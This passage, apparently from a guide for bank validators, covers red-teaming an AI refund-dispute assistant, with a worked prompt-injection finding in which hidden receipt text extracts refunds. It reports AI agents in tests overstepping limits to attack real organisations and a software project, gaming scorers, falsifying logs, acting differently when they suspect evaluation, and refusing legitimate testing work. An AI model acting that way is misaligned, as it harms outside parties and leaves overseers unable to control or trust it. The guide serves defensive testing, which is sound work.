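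A stronger result comes from the most recent test, for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a well-defended imitation of a company network and planted no route into it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no security staff to respond, its configuration gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Even so, a bank can no longer assume that only people can find a new route through several machines.

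Testing still needs people where it is hard to know what counts as harm. A tool that searches for undeserved refunds will miss a case where the system closes an honest guest's dispute because of a hotel's small print, unless someone has already made that a goal. A person who knows the disputes department may also know that its clerks approve almost anything on a Friday afternoon.

Some attacking agents also leave gaps by refusing legitimate testing work. Dheekonda has seen this happen because the underlying model treated the goal as harmful. If the tool's report shows no successes for a goal, the testers should check whether the tool attempted it.

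### Containing the test

The owner should assume that an attack on the copy will succeed completely, and arrange matters so that it still hurts nobody. Security specialists call the data, money and equipment that a compromised component can reach its blast radius. For the dispute assistant, five precautions keep it small:

- **Separate credentials.** The copy has its own keys, and the live systems reject them. The testers confirm this by presenting a test key to the live refund tool before they begin, with its owner's agreement.
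- **Dummy data.** Every customer, account and receipt is invented, so a leak exposes nobody.
- **Blocked outside connections.** The copy can reach the rented language model and nothing else outside the test environment.
- **Spending limits.** An automated attacker can run up a large bill while everyone is asleep. At $168 a run, 100 runs would cost $16,800.
- **A person who can stop the run.** Being reachable by telephone is not enough for an automated run, so that person should watch it as it happens.

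A test environment documented as offline may still be connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during supposedly offline tests that had internet access. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which came to light in August when staff gathered more transcripts for outside reviewers. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment takes a minute and would reveal this fault.

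Telling an agent its limits helps, but not enough to replace the technical barrier. Anthropic gave its models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes (enclosed environments for running software) and left something useful just outside. A second, sealed sandbox surrounded the first, so an agent that got out could do no damage. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent models looked or reached outside 21% to 32% of the time. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less, or up to about 20 in every 1,000 runs.

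### Two tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, to measure how well they could exploit known software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through a service their sandboxes shared. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

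The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small falsifications. METR's reviewers could not read everything and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall account. Still, the case is a good reason to store logs where the attacking agent cannot write to them, and to compare them with an independent record such as the refund ledger.

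In the same month, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

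AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports on simulated repeats of the incident. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when researchers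 edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

Impossible tasks also contributed to AISI's incident. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, although agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too. AISI's remedy is to check beforehand that each task has a permitted solution. A bank cannot be sure of this, because a well-defended dispute assistant may have no weakness for the agent to find. The bank can instead accept "no attack found" as a valid result and end the run after a fixed number of attempts.

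A bank does not need all these precautions for every test. For example, a script that uploads 600 prepared receipts can do nothing else. The risk grows when the attacker is an agent that chooses its own actions, especially when it can run programs or reach the internet.

### When the model suspects a test

Containment makes the copy less like the live system, and language models can often tell that they are being tested. In an AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The clues include invented data, tools whose answers contradict one another, and obstacles that seem deliberate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models may recognise an environment as artificial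 even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. According to Anthropic's automated analysis, awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 43% of transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

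Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in a test and badly afterwards, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding it. An OpenAI study of six models found the opposite pattern on one test of whether a model respects warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models did between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real work.

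In the study, when the model guessed correctly what the test measured, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the genuine warnings for an attack. The study covered just six models and matched tests to real work only approximately. Still, models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

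A success rate measured on the copy of the dispute assistant could therefore be higher or lower than the live system's. Testers can reduce the gap by giving invented customers ordinary names and histories, and by renewing the test data when the supplier changes the model. They can also measure part of the gap by comparing how often the two systems approve similar honest claims. If the live assistant approves 92% of a certain kind and the copy approves 80%, something about the copy is affecting the results, whether or not the model is responding to signs of a test.

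A refund that reaches the copy's ledger still proves that the surrounding software would allow the payment. Repeated refusals are weaker evidence, since the language model might have behaved differently with a real customer. Testers can be more confident about controls that do not depend on the language model, such as a $200 limit in the refund tool's code.

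## Reporting, fixing, retesting and deciding whether to approve

After a successful attack on the copy, the testers know far more about the attack than the people who have to act on it. A developer needs enough detail to repeat the attack and fix the fault, while the head of disputes needs to know what the attack could cost. Both will probably reread the written finding months later, when the bank changes the assistant and few people remember the test.

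### A finding in full

Take the dishonest shop's receipt, whose small print presented a $180 refund as already approved. The testers might report it like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Small print on a receipt obtains a refund that the bank does not owe |
| Path | The customer uploads the receipt. The receipt reader passes the small print to the language model, which sends a false merchant and date to the fraud model. The fraud model returns 0.12. The language model asks the refund tool for $180, and the tool pays. |
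| Conditions | Ordinary customer account on the test copy, receipt filter on, one upload per claim. The appendix lists every version and permission. |
| Success rate | 12 refunds from 20 uploads, or 60% (95% confidence interval 36% to 81%). Without the small print, none from 20. Code checked the refund ledger each time. |
| Impact | Observed: $180 per successful claim. Estimated: 500 claims in a month would cost the bank $54,000 (range $32,400 to $72,900) and the attacker $15,000. |
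| Root cause | The refund tool treats a request from the language model as proof that the claim meets the refund policy. |
| Controls that failed | The filter did not recognise the small print as an instruction. The system prompt's warning about text in receipts did not reliably work. The fraud model scored details supplied by the language model. |
| Control that held | The tool refused every request above $200. |
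| Not tested | Receipts in languages other than English |
| Suggested repair | Separate code checks each claim against the policy before the tool pays. The fraud model takes the merchant and date from the bank's own payment record. |

The root cause deserves the most thought. The best answer is probably that the refund tool didn't check the policy itself, because no replay ended in a payment once it did. The language model did follow the instructions in the receipt, but reporting that as the root cause wouldn't help much, because the bank can't change a rented model and the next receipt may use different words.

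The impact entry separates what the testers saw from what they calculated. The range of $32,400 to $72,900 reflects only the uncertainty in the success rate and assumes nobody at the bank reacts. If the fraud staff noticed the shop after 50 claims, the loss would be about $5,400.

### Rating severity

Testers often label findings "high", "medium" or "low", and two testers can easily choose different labels for the same finding. Nagaraj and Lee offer a formula instead, adapted from the one banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt it would lose, times the amount owed. For a $10,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss, that is $80. The version for agents is

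> expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

For the dispute assistant, probability can be the measured share of attack attempts that succeed. Severity can be the share of the damage that the bank can't reverse, and blast radius can be the value of everything the attack can reach. Suppose the bank recovers 10% of improper refunds before the customer withdraws the money. Severity is then 90%.

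Suppose the testers also found that, in one of 50 attempts, hidden text caused the assistant to attach a file of all 10,000 open disputes to its reply. The bank estimates the cost at $50 a customer, or $500,000, and nobody can undo the leak.

| Case | Probability | Severity | Blast radius | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, one claim | 60% | 90% | $180 | $97 |
| Refund, 500 claims | 60% | 90% | $90,000 | $48,600 |
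| Refund, with at most 10 automatic claims per shop | 60% | 90% | $1,800 | $972 |
| Leak, one attempt | 2% | 100% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Leak, 500 attempts | Almost 100% | 100% | $500,000 | About $500,000 |

Repeated attempts affect the two findings differently. Each refund claim can win at most $180, so making 500 claims multiplies the possible loss. One successful leak exposes everything, so further attempts increase the chance of a leak rather than the amount lost. Ranking the findings by their success rates per attempt, 60% and 2%, would therefore put them in the wrong order.

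One success in 50 is weak evidence, and the true rate could be as low as 0.05%. Even at that rate, 500 independent attempts would have about a 22% chance of causing the leak, for an expected harm of roughly $110,000. The ranking therefore holds despite the uncertainty in the success rate, but it depends on the $50, which is a guess. Testers should report all three factors so that a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

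Multiplying average values of the three factors still underestimates the loss when one cause worsens several of them at once.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An average is a poor guide to a loss that the bank could not accept even once, so Nagaraj and Lee also consider limits on the worst outcomes. They argue that no amount of detection can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible.

Suppose the bank requires that its average loss in the worst 1% of months stay below $100,000. If the $500,000 leak happens in 2% of months, the worst 1% all contain a leak, so their average loss is $500,000. An alarm that always sounds one minute after a leak does not change that average. The bank can meet its limit with either of two measures that act before the harm. It can make the leak happen in fewer than 0.2% of months, so that leaks account for less than a fifth of the worst 1%, or it can limit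 the assistant's access to fewer than 2,000 records.

Improper refunds are different because the bank can reverse some of them. If it held every refund for a day, a good alarm could prevent most of the loss.

Nagaraj and Lee openly assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Their conclusion follows almost at once when that is true, but the assumption does not always hold. If the software held every reply with an attachment until a clerk had read it, the clerk could stop the leak. Whether the check happens before the reply goes out matters more than whether it is called "detection" or "prevention", and a tester can establish the timing from the timestamps in the full trace.

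Nagaraj and Lee also argue that removing a dangerous ability from an agent works against attackers of any skill, whereas a detector has to improve as attackers do. If the assistant's credential opens only the current customer's case, an attacker who writes a cleverer hidden instruction still can't use it to fetch the other 9,999. They warn that, in their model, better detection can push an attacker towards the irreversible harm. A bank that watches refunds closely but leaves customer records within the assistant's reach could have that problem. The model's parameters are invented, so it can't be used to work out how much to spend on each control.

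### Weaknesses that have no patch

Developers can often fix ordinary software by finding and correcting the faulty lines, but many weaknesses in learned components can't be traced to particular lines. The behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values at once, and nobody can identify which ones made the model wrongly accept a receipt. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that researchers have spent over a decade studying altered images that fool classifiers and have made little progress on stopping them. Prompt injection has no general fix either, because the model processes instructions and data together.

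Security specialists have faced this situation before. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors that has no general fix. The industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of defence.

They recommend recording a class of weakness separately from its instances. In conventional security, the CWE list catalogues types of weakness, such as failing to check a user's input, and the separate CVE list catalogues individual flaws in particular products. For the dispute assistant, the class is "the language model may follow instructions in a document", and the grey note on this shop's receipt is an instance.

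The distinction prevents a common mistake in closing findings. A developer adds the note's wording to the filter, the original receipt no longer works as an attack, and somebody marks the problem as solved, although the bank has dealt with only one instance. The bank should keep the class on its list of open risks for as long as the assistant reads documents, and record what limits the damage. The missing policy check in the refund tool is ordinary code, so the bank can repair it completely.

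### Comparing repairs and testing them again

The three factors in the expected-harm formula help in choosing a repair. Retraining and filtering lower the probability of a harmful action. Narrower permissions mainly reduce the blast radius, and sometimes make the action impossible. Human approval can lower the probability, or the severity if it comes after a temporary payment.

| Repair | Main limitation | How to retest it |
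|---|---|---|
| Retrain or replace a model | May change unrelated behaviour; only the supplier can retrain a rented model | Repeat every earlier finding, use variations kept out of the training data, and check honest claims |
| Filter receipts | Attackers can reword the text; honest customers lose some valid claims | Let testers study the filter and write new attacks, then repeat the test with it off |
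| Narrow permissions | The assistant may lose a useful function | Send forbidden requests straight to the tool, using the assistant's own credential, and look for other routes |
| Require human approval | Costs time; reviewers may approve too readily | Put test claims in the normal queue and count how many the reviewers stop |

Permissions are usually the easiest to retest. If the tool's code rejects any refund that the payment record does not support, the rule works the same way each time, so reading the code and trying a few cases can give strong evidence. Testers should still try to get around it, perhaps with two requests for $90. A model or filter needs many more attempts, because several failed attacks in a row may be luck.

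In the replays, switching to a different language model reduced the payments but did not stop them. The policy check stopped them, although the original model kept generating payment requests. The retest report should record those requests as well as the refusals, or somebody may later remove the check in the belief that the model no longer makes them.

Human approval may do little in practice. At $10 a claim, having clerks approve all 10,000 disputes would cost $100,000 a month, about twice the expected harm from the refund attack. Sending them only the 300 riskiest claims in a day would be cheaper, but one clerk with six working hours would have 72 seconds for each claim, including the time to open the receipt. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports the regulator's warning that a reviewer needs expertise, information,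 authority and enough capacity, and that clicking a button to approve is not necessarily oversight. The retest should therefore use an ordinary day's workload and clerks who don't know which claims are tests. Their manager has to agree to this beforehand.

### Changes that call for a new test

A successful retest applies only to the versions tested. Payzun and colleagues want banks to treat any change of language model, retriever, prompt template, tool definition or safeguard as a controlled change that triggers regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything has become worse. These tests should cover cases the bank has already accepted, known failures and high-risk scenarios. A better benchmark score is no reason to skip them, because a newer model may be more accurate on average but use tools less reliably.

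For the dispute assistant, the bank could agree the minimum in advance:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New language model, or an unannounced new version | All findings, honest claims and some new attacks written for this model |
| Edited system prompt | Attacks through messages and receipts, plus honest claims |
| New tool, or a refund limit raised from $200 to $500 | The threat model, direct requests to the tool and attacks that combine tools |
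| Updated receipt reader | Whether small print, hidden layers and other formats reach the language model |
| Rebuilt policy index or new editing rights | Planted policy documents |
| Retrained fraud model or a new cutoff | The automated evasion search and the known low-scoring patterns |

Raising the refund limit more than doubles the possible loss from each successful claim, so it affects risk even though it may look like a business decision. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) makes the general point that new authority can change an agent's risk even when the model stays the same.

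Software can detect some of these changes by comparing the current versions and permissions with the last approved set. If the supplier's model returns a new version number, the bank can suspend automatic refunds until the system passes a short set of tests. A newly published attack or an unexplained loss should also trigger a test, even if nothing inside the bank has changed.

### Telling the supplier

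The sample finding may also be useful outside the bank. The supplier of the receipt reader may be able to flag text too faint for a person to notice, and the supplier of the language model can train later versions to resist the attack. Other banks may use the same products, so the same attack could work on them. Nagaraj and Lee make this shared dependence central to their argument about financial stability, because one fault in a common model can affect many institutions at once.

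Conventional security usually follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and allows time for a repair before making details public. The bank should send the receipt, the exact versions, the number of attempts and the evidence of the result, without any real customer's data. It should also explain what the attack achieved, because a supplier told only that "your model followed a note" may reply that this is a known limitation.

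Sinha and colleagues expect weaknesses that can't be patched to need longer timetables and more coordination. Openly downloadable models are especially hard to deal with, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have. Sinha and colleagues prefer to extend existing disclosure centres to cover AI, because attackers combine faults in models with faults in ordinary software, though some specialists want separate centres.

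OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 case in which CAISI's testers found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Both flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's defences. The testers then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the full sequence worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. A disclosure process that handled only AI faults, or only software faults, would have covered only part of this attack.

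Suppliers also need to keep banks informed. According to the National Law Review, banks may want contracts that cover notice of model changes, incident reports, help with investigations and audit rights. Without such terms, a bank may first learn of a break-in at a supplier from news reports.

### The decision and its evidence

Payzun and colleagues propose that validation end with an evidence package that supports approval, conditional approval or rejection. It has five parts, which could look like this for the dispute assistant:

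| Part of the package | Contents |
|---|---|
| Quantitative results | Success rates for each attacker's goal, with the number of attempts and the limits, and the share of honest claims handled correctly |
| Qualitative findings | Reviews of design and governance, such as whether one employee can change a policy alone |
| Failure modes | The ways in which the assistant fails, including obeying receipts and splitting large refunds |
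| Remediation actions | Each repair, the person responsible and the result of the retest |
| Lifecycle controls | Monitoring, triggers for new tests and the means of switching the assistant off |

Payzun and colleagues warn against reporting only overall scores, because an average can hide a rare and severe failure. The leak in one of 50 attempts would barely change an overall figure based on thousands of attacks, so it should be reported separately. They also advise banks to define acceptable and unsafe behaviour before choosing how to measure it. This makes it harder for a project team with a launch date to decide, after seeing the results, that a 5% failure rate is tolerable.

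With both findings still open, the bank should not approve the assistant, because the owner ruled out any leak of another customer's dispute. It could approve a smaller product that answers questions about policy and cannot access customer records or the refund tool.

Suppose developers restrict the assistant's credential to the current customer's case and the leak disappears on retest, but the policy check for refunds will take another month. The bank could approve the assistant on condition that it handles no more than ten claims per shop automatically, which would leave an expected harm of $972 a month from each dishonest shop. A fraudster with 50 shops could still file 500 claims, so the bank might also limit the total number of automatic refunds in a day. Each condition needs a date, a named person and preferably software that enforces it. If the policy check is late, automatic refunds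 should stop.

Someone then has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these controls. Neither testers nor validators should do this, because they would later have to judge a risk they had approved themselves. The head of disputes is responsible for refund losses, and is therefore the natural person to accept a limited amount of them. A possible leak of 10,000 customers' records affects people well outside that department, so senior management should decide whether to accept that risk. The signed statement should give the amount, the main assumptions and an expiry date, because a rating of "low" alone gives later readers almost no information.

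### What regulators ask for

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, which introduces an examiners' framework for AI and gives American banks a better idea of what examiners may look for. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) groups 16 components, including cybersecurity and testing, under six headings, and suggests that controls could be stricter where the possible consequences are greater. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

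The OCC's list of testing methods includes adversarial tests, red teaming and language models used as judges, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. According to Steptoe, the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when updates, prompts or suppliers' changes alter its behaviour.

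The OCC treats prompt injection as a cybersecurity threat, particularly where an agent can see sensitive information or carry out transactions. Morrison Foerster notes that examiners may count an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker can target. The sample finding rests on similar reasoning, since the refund tool's trust in the language model mattered more than the wording on the receipt.

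Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that a bank may write an agent's limits in testable terms and treat any action outside them as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if the assistant paid an honest $380 claim as two refunds of $190, the control would have failed although the customer received the right amount.

None of this creates a new requirement. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from the framework is not enough to justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism from examiners. But existing law still applies, and a bank that gives a customer false information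 can't use a language model's error as a defense.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protections must address poisoned data or models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

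These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on creditworthiness, so the dispute assistant's fraud score would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A bank that used the same techniques to decide on loans would have to prepare for those rules.

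### The charge of theatre

Some critics regard red teaming as theatre. A company hires people to attack its product, announces that it has fixed what they found, and launches on the date it had planned. The testers cannot prove that no other flaws exist, so the company can justify going ahead after almost any result.

The critics are right that testing cannot prove a system secure. A thousand failed attacks on a language model do not show that the next one will fail, and a bank that presents them as a guarantee is misleading its customers or itself. The critics also have a point about incentives, because the company being tested often chooses the testers, the scope and the parts of the report that outsiders see.

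A test can justify a decision without proving that a model has no flaws. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if the controls are adequate. The bank can assume that some receipt will always fool the language model, then test whether the refund tool pays when that happens. If the tool's code checks every claim against the bank's own records, the bank has reason to trust it without having imagined every possible receipt. The bank has no comparable assurance about the language model, so approval should depend as little as possible on the model behaving well.

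A manager can judge whether a test will be useful by asking, before it starts, which results would delay the launch or remove a function. In the example, the leak led to a refusal of approval and then to a narrower credential. If nobody can name a result that would change the plan, the bank has little reason to pay for the test.

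## The skills model validators need

A bank may ask its model validators to judge whether a security test was good, even if none of them has attacked a computer. They already have several of the skills they need, and they can learn to review a test before they can run one.

### What validators already bring

A validator can calculate whether 19 failed attacks prove much, or whether a judge's mistakes account for most of the reported successes. Conventional security work seldom requires such calculations.

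Statistics can also help estimate what a test missed. Suppose two teams test the dispute assistant separately. The first finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds ten, with six on both lists. The second team found half of the weaknesses the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which puts the total near 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, and it leaves out any that neither team could have found.

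Validators also know how to design an experiment. They can borrow the positive control from laboratory work, which is a case where the right answer is known to be "yes". Before the test, someone plants a weakness in the copy of the assistant, such as an account that can open other customers' disputes. If the testers miss it, their failure to find similar faults is weak evidence that there are none.

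Validators' knowledge of the business also saves time. A validator who has worked on dispute losses knows that hotels often charge a deposit and a final bill separately, so two charges from one hotel may not be a mistake. Validators are used to tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions in writing, which the Federal Reserve and OCC cite as one use of documentation. They are also used to telling developers things they don't want to hear.

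Model validators' habit of dismissing outliers can mislead them in security testing. A validator may reasonably ignore a single bizarre result among 10,000, but a security tester would investigate it first.

### Eight skills to learn

It is easy to mistake knowing about a skill for having it, so each skill below comes with a task that would be hard to complete without it.

| Skill | What to learn | Task that shows mastery |
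|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who could gain, by what route and at what cost | Rank five attack paths through an unfamiliar system; an experienced tester then spends an hour looking for a cheaper one and fails |
| Web and access-control security | How software identifies users and decides what each may do | Log in as one invented customer and establish whether that account can read or change another's case |
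| Reading code and logs | How to follow a value from the upload form to the payment | Explain why two similar claims ended differently, and point to the line of code responsible |
| Language models and agents | What text reaches the model, which tools it can call and what it stores | Build a small assistant with two tools and write out everything the model reads at each step |
| Attack design | How to learn from a failed attempt | Get past a control that blocked the first attempt, and show which change made the difference |
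| Test automation | How to run and record many attempts | Write a script that submits 200 claims and counts software errors separately from failed attacks |
| Safe and lawful conduct | Permission, limits and the handling of data | Write the rules for testing a rented service, then stop correctly when an instructor slips in a record marked as real |
| Writing findings | How to describe a cause that someone can repair | Give the finding to a developer who missed the test and can reproduce and fix the fault without asking a question |

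Access control is probably the least familiar of these skills to a statistician. Software has to determine who a user is (authentication) and what that user may do (authorisation). Authorisation is harder with an agent. When the dispute assistant calls the refund tool, the tool receives the assistant's credential, which is the same for every customer. Unless the surrounding code also passes on the customer's identity, the tool cannot check whether that customer may have the refund.

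A validator needs to read code well enough to notice such a gap, which is much easier than writing a whole program. Suppose the refund tool contains these lines:

```
def refund(request):
    if request.amount > 200:
        return send_to_reviewer(request)
    pay(request.account, request.amount)
```

The $200 limit works, but a tester would ask where `request.account` comes from. If the language model fills it in, hidden text on a receipt could send an honest customer's refund to a thief's account. Taking the account from the bank's record of the original purchase would fix this. These lines also don't check that there was a purchase.

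### Evidence of a skills gap

Surveys report shortages of both model-risk and security staff. In a 2024 survey by RMA, a bankers' association, 69% of respondents named cost as a main obstacle to expanding model validation, and 56% named talent. ProSight's *Professionals Assess Practice Under SR 11-7, Durable Themes for SR 26-2* reports that in 2026 banks of all sizes still said they had too few model-risk staff. *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that model-risk teams are also getting more AI work without more resources.

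IT Brew's *Headcount grew in 2025 but skills shortages remains an issue* (2025) describes a survey of 16,029 security professionals by ISC2, which certifies them. The share reporting a staff shortage fell from 68% to 63%, but 59% said they had a critical or significant need for skills. ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down* reports that ISC2's respondents wanted AI skills most. 41% named AI, and 36% named cloud security.

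In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of almost 1,000 people, skills gaps overtook headcount as the bigger problem for the first time in the report's three years. SANS also warns that AI is automating the entry-level work in which security staff used to learn their trade. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in reporting a skills gap, but the automation of entry-level work should worry a bank that hopes to hire experienced testers later.

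This is weak evidence about validators, because the surveys collect people's opinions of their own organisations and did not require anyone to attack a system or judge a test report. Jain (2026), a validation officer at NatWest Group, addresses validators' skills more directly and describes a widening gap between technical experts and governance specialists. Jain thinks validators need to be able to work with code, controls and committees, and recommends joint training and rotating people between jobs. This view is plausible, but it is one practitioner's opinion.

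A bank that wants a validator who can test an agent will have to write much of the job description itself, because job standards provide some vocabulary but little detail. The NICE Framework, an American standard for describing cybersecurity work that NIST maintains, has a "competency area" for AI security. The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines this as the ability to protect AI from attack, contain it adequately, and reduce the threat from AI when it or its users have malicious intent. NIST planned only a broad, basic set of knowledge and skills for the area, and expected that some job descriptions would need AI tasks added. *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, released in April 2026, introduced a work role for managing supply-chain risk, which is relevant to anyone testing a rented model.

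### Two fields that seldom meet

Research on red teaming shows a similar split. Sinha and colleagues cite a review that most of them also worked on, which covered 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper reported exploiting an AI component, but none described agreeing on goals and rules beforehand, scanning for weaknesses, analysing the weaknesses found, or exploiting conventional software. The cyber papers covered more of the stages of a test, but none reported exploiting an AI component.

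The contrast between the AI and cyber papers may partly reflect how they were sorted. A paper about attacking a language model would naturally be classed as an AI paper, so it's not surprising that there were none among the cyber papers. Published papers are also a poor record of practice, because commercial teams have little reason to publish how they agreed the scope of a test with a client. Microsoft's team, which broke into an AI video service through outdated video software, evidently does both kinds of testing. Still, a validator learning from these papers would need the cyber ones to see how to plan a test and the AI ones to see a model attacked.

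Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers take the easiest route into a system, regardless of which profession is responsible for it. Cyber red teams already have agreed rules of engagement, mature tools and procedures for reporting flaws, and they have previously adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. Building all this again for AI would be slow and expensive.

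They illustrate the effects of poor coordination with a method of extracting training data from language models. The researchers who discovered it told OpenAI, which fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had the same one. This is a good argument for sharing findings between companies but a weaker one for merging the two fields, since a disclosure centre devoted to AI might have alerted Google just as well.

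Those who disagree want separate bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), with their own rules, as well as separate disclosure centres. They fear that security's established structure would not suit a technology that is changing so fast. Peterson (2025) argues in *AI Red Teaming* that traditional security measures are not equipped for systems that behave unpredictably, absorb biases and respond to subtle manipulation. Peterson works in marketing for TrojAI, a company that sells AI security.

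A better reason for separate methods is that some serious harms involve no intruder. A chatbot may give dangerous advice to a distressed teenager who only wanted to talk. Conventional security mostly protects organisations from outsiders and is little help in deciding what the chatbot should have said. Sinha and colleagues accept part of this argument and advise security teams to bring in psychologists or other specialists when testing for such harms.

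Cybersecurity and AI practitioners do not always mean the same thing by "red teaming". *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the term as relatively well understood in cybersecurity but less clearly defined in AI. Majumdar and colleagues use it more broadly than either group. They regard red teaming as a way for a whole organisation, including legal staff and managers, to ask what it did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real use.

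The case for merging is stronger for the dispute assistant, because most routes to the losses its owner fears involve ordinary software. The second view is more useful for a companionship app. A validator needs both sets of methods but doesn't have to settle which institutions should exist. The security methods take longer to learn.

### Who should run the test

A bank can have its own validators attack the assistant. They know the business, they are available whenever somebody changes the assistant, and what they learn stays in the bank. But they take a long time to train, and someone who tests twice a year will forget a lot between tests. They may also end up judging their own work. A validator who spent ten days attacking the assistant is badly placed to decide whether that was enough, so a colleague should review the test.

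Alternatively, validators can commission specialists and review the results. The Federal Reserve and OCC expect a bank that uses outside help with model risk to oversee the work properly, define everyone's role and make the work part of its own risk management. Sinha and colleagues divide the duties in more detail. The client sets the scope, the adversaries to imitate and the evidence it wants, and gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The testers help write the rules from experience and keep to them. Hiring specialists gives the bank skilled people quickly, but a client who knows little about attacks cannot easily tell a thorough test from a poor one. The specialists may also spend days learning how disputes work.

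In a mixed team, a security tester might work with a validator and an experienced disputes clerk, with a developer on call to answer questions. The clerk can tell whether a forged receipt would fool anyone, and the validator can stop the team from drawing conclusions from only three attempts. Mixed teams are harder to schedule, and people who work closely with developers can become reluctant to embarrass them. The case for mixed teams rests on argument and interviews, since none of the works cited here measures how different team arrangements compare.

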